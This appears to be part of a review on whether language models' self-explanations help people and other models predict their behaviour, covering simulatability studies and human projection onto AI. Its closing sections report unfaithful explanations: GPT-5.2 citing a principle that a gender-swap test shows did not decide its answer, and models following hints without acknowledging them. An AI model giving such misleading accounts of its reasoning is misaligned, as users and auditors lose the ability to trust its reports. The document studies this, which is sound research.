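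### Do self-explanations help predict behaviour?

A model's explanation can be imperfect and still useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this on 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, using questions about health, business and ethics. For example, a model judged whether a patient had heart disease and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted the first model's answer for a similar patient from the same dataset, first without the explanation and then with it.

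Comparing the two predictions adds the baseline that precision lacks. The researchers divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If accuracy rises from 70% to 79%, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%. The 18 models' explanations produced gains of 11% to 37%, so they contain information about how the models will behave.

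Some of that information could come from any sensible explanation, so the researchers replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did slightly better. The GPT-5 family had the largest difference, with a gain of 35.9% from its own explanations and 31.7%, or about nine-tenths as much, from those of other models. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. The consistent difference supports this conclusion, but most of the gain did not depend on such knowledge.

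Explanations also misled the predictors. In 5% to 15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predicted the wrong answer after reading the explanation. Randomness in the models' answers explains part of the shortfall but not most of it. For Qwen3-32B, the gain was 35.6%, while a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have reached 77.8%.

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) suggests that language models used as predictors often bypass the explanation and rely on their knowledge of the task. In that study, explanations helped most with labels that are easy to confuse, such as "anger" and "annoyance". A small gain from an explanation can therefore mean that it was poor or that the predictor hardly needed it.

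People may also benefit less from these explanations than language models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) had 28 people predict GPT-4's answers to reworded questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. One AI judge improved by about 15 percentage points and another by about 31, although some of that gain may come from the judges declining to guess until they saw an explanation.

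### What readers add

A prediction can also fail because the reader generalises wrongly from an accurate explanation. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that omnivores can use chopsticks. A reader who knows that pigs are omnivores expects it to answer "yes" to "Can pigs use chopsticks?". If the model doesn't class pigs as omnivores, it can answer "no" without contradicting its explanation. The test still counts this as a mismatch, because it relies on the reader and the model sharing the same background knowledge.

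In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) argue that readers fill gaps in an explanation with assumptions about how people think. They cite evidence that readers do this more when the explanation is in ordinary language.

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, measured a similar effect with pictures. Participants guessed which of two labels an image classifier had chosen. Without explanations, they picked the image's true label in 73% of trials, although the classifier had been right about only 30 of the 89 images. They seem to have assumed that the classifier would label the images as they would.

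According to the theory, people given a heatmap compare it with the one they would have drawn for each label. In symbols,

P(label | heatmap, image) ∝ P(heatmap | label, image) × P(label | image).

The second-to-last factor is higher when the heatmap resembles the person's own, and the last factor is what the person would have guessed without a heatmap. Predictions from this formula had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the participants' answers. Heatmaps improved the accuracy of guesses by about 14 percentage points when the classifier was wrong, and slightly reduced it when the classifier was right. The study didn't test written explanations. People seem likely to make a similar comparison with them, but this needs a separate experiment.

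People also project their own choices and abilities onto language models:

- In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), a laboratory experiment, people's predictions of an AI's choices leaned towards what people in general, and they themselves, would choose.
- Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 19,000 examples of people generalising from a model's successes and failures. Where mistakes are costly, more capable models could do worse on the questions people chose to give them, because their abilities didn't follow the pattern people expected.
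- *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that defines "metaphor" correctly but fails to recognise metaphors in a text. With a person, the definition would be good evidence of the skill.

People also struggle to identify which steps in a chain of thought affect later ones. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, gave 80 people texts in which models solved simple maths problems, and asked which of four earlier sentences would, if deleted, change a later one. They were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

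This result is better evidence that people can't predict the wording of a chain of thought than that they can't follow its argument. In one text, the later sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters". Deleting an earlier sentence that gave the same distance didn't change it, presumably because the original question also contained the number. As with the two watermarks, removing one copy of the information hides the fact that the model uses it. The later sentence did change when "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" was deleted.

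Lack (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, recommends discouraging people from asking models for reasons at all, because fluent reasons invite undeserved trust. The rise in confidence that Hong and Roth observed supports this worry, but people who stopped asking would also lose the predictive information that Mayne and colleagues found. A user can instead ask a follow-up question whose answer should be predictable from the explanation. The method in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) goes further by having the model write an edit to the input that should change its answer, then testing that edit. The edit should be small, since replacing most of the input would change the answer whatever the original reason was.

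### Behaviour or honesty?

Testing a model on a changed input can refute expectations about what it does or how honestly it describes what it does. An example from Mayne and colleagues refutes both kinds. GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

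If the answers stay the same in repeated runs, they show that the stated principle didn't decide the first case. They also violate the norm that a pedestrian's gender shouldn't decide who dies. If the model had given a preference for saving women as its explanation, that explanation would have predicted the second answer, but the model's behaviour would have been no better. "Honesty" here means only that the explanation matches the behaviour, since neither answer shows whether the model had access to its real reason and withheld it.

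The hint experiments also test both expectations. If a hint changes a model's answer, the model has violated the norm that it should answer from the question itself. If it also doesn't acknowledge the hint, it has violated the norm that it should disclose what influenced it. Multiplying Young's rates gives a rough estimate of how often each model followed a hint without acknowledging it.

| Model | Followed the hint | Acknowledged it when followed | Followed without acknowledging |
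|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | about 5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | about 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | about 10% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | about 14% |

DeepSeek-R1 followed hints almost twice as often as Seed-1.6-Flash, but it less often did so without acknowledging them. An auditor would therefore prefer Seed-1.6-Flash if they looked only at changed answers and DeepSeek-R1 if they cared mainly about disclosure.

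Mayne and colleagues point out that hint experiments become less informative as models improve, because capable models follow misleading hints less often. A model that ignores every hint passes the test of behaviour, but there are then no cases for testing whether its explanations disclose a hint's influence. The experiment therefore can't show whether its explanations are honest about other influences.
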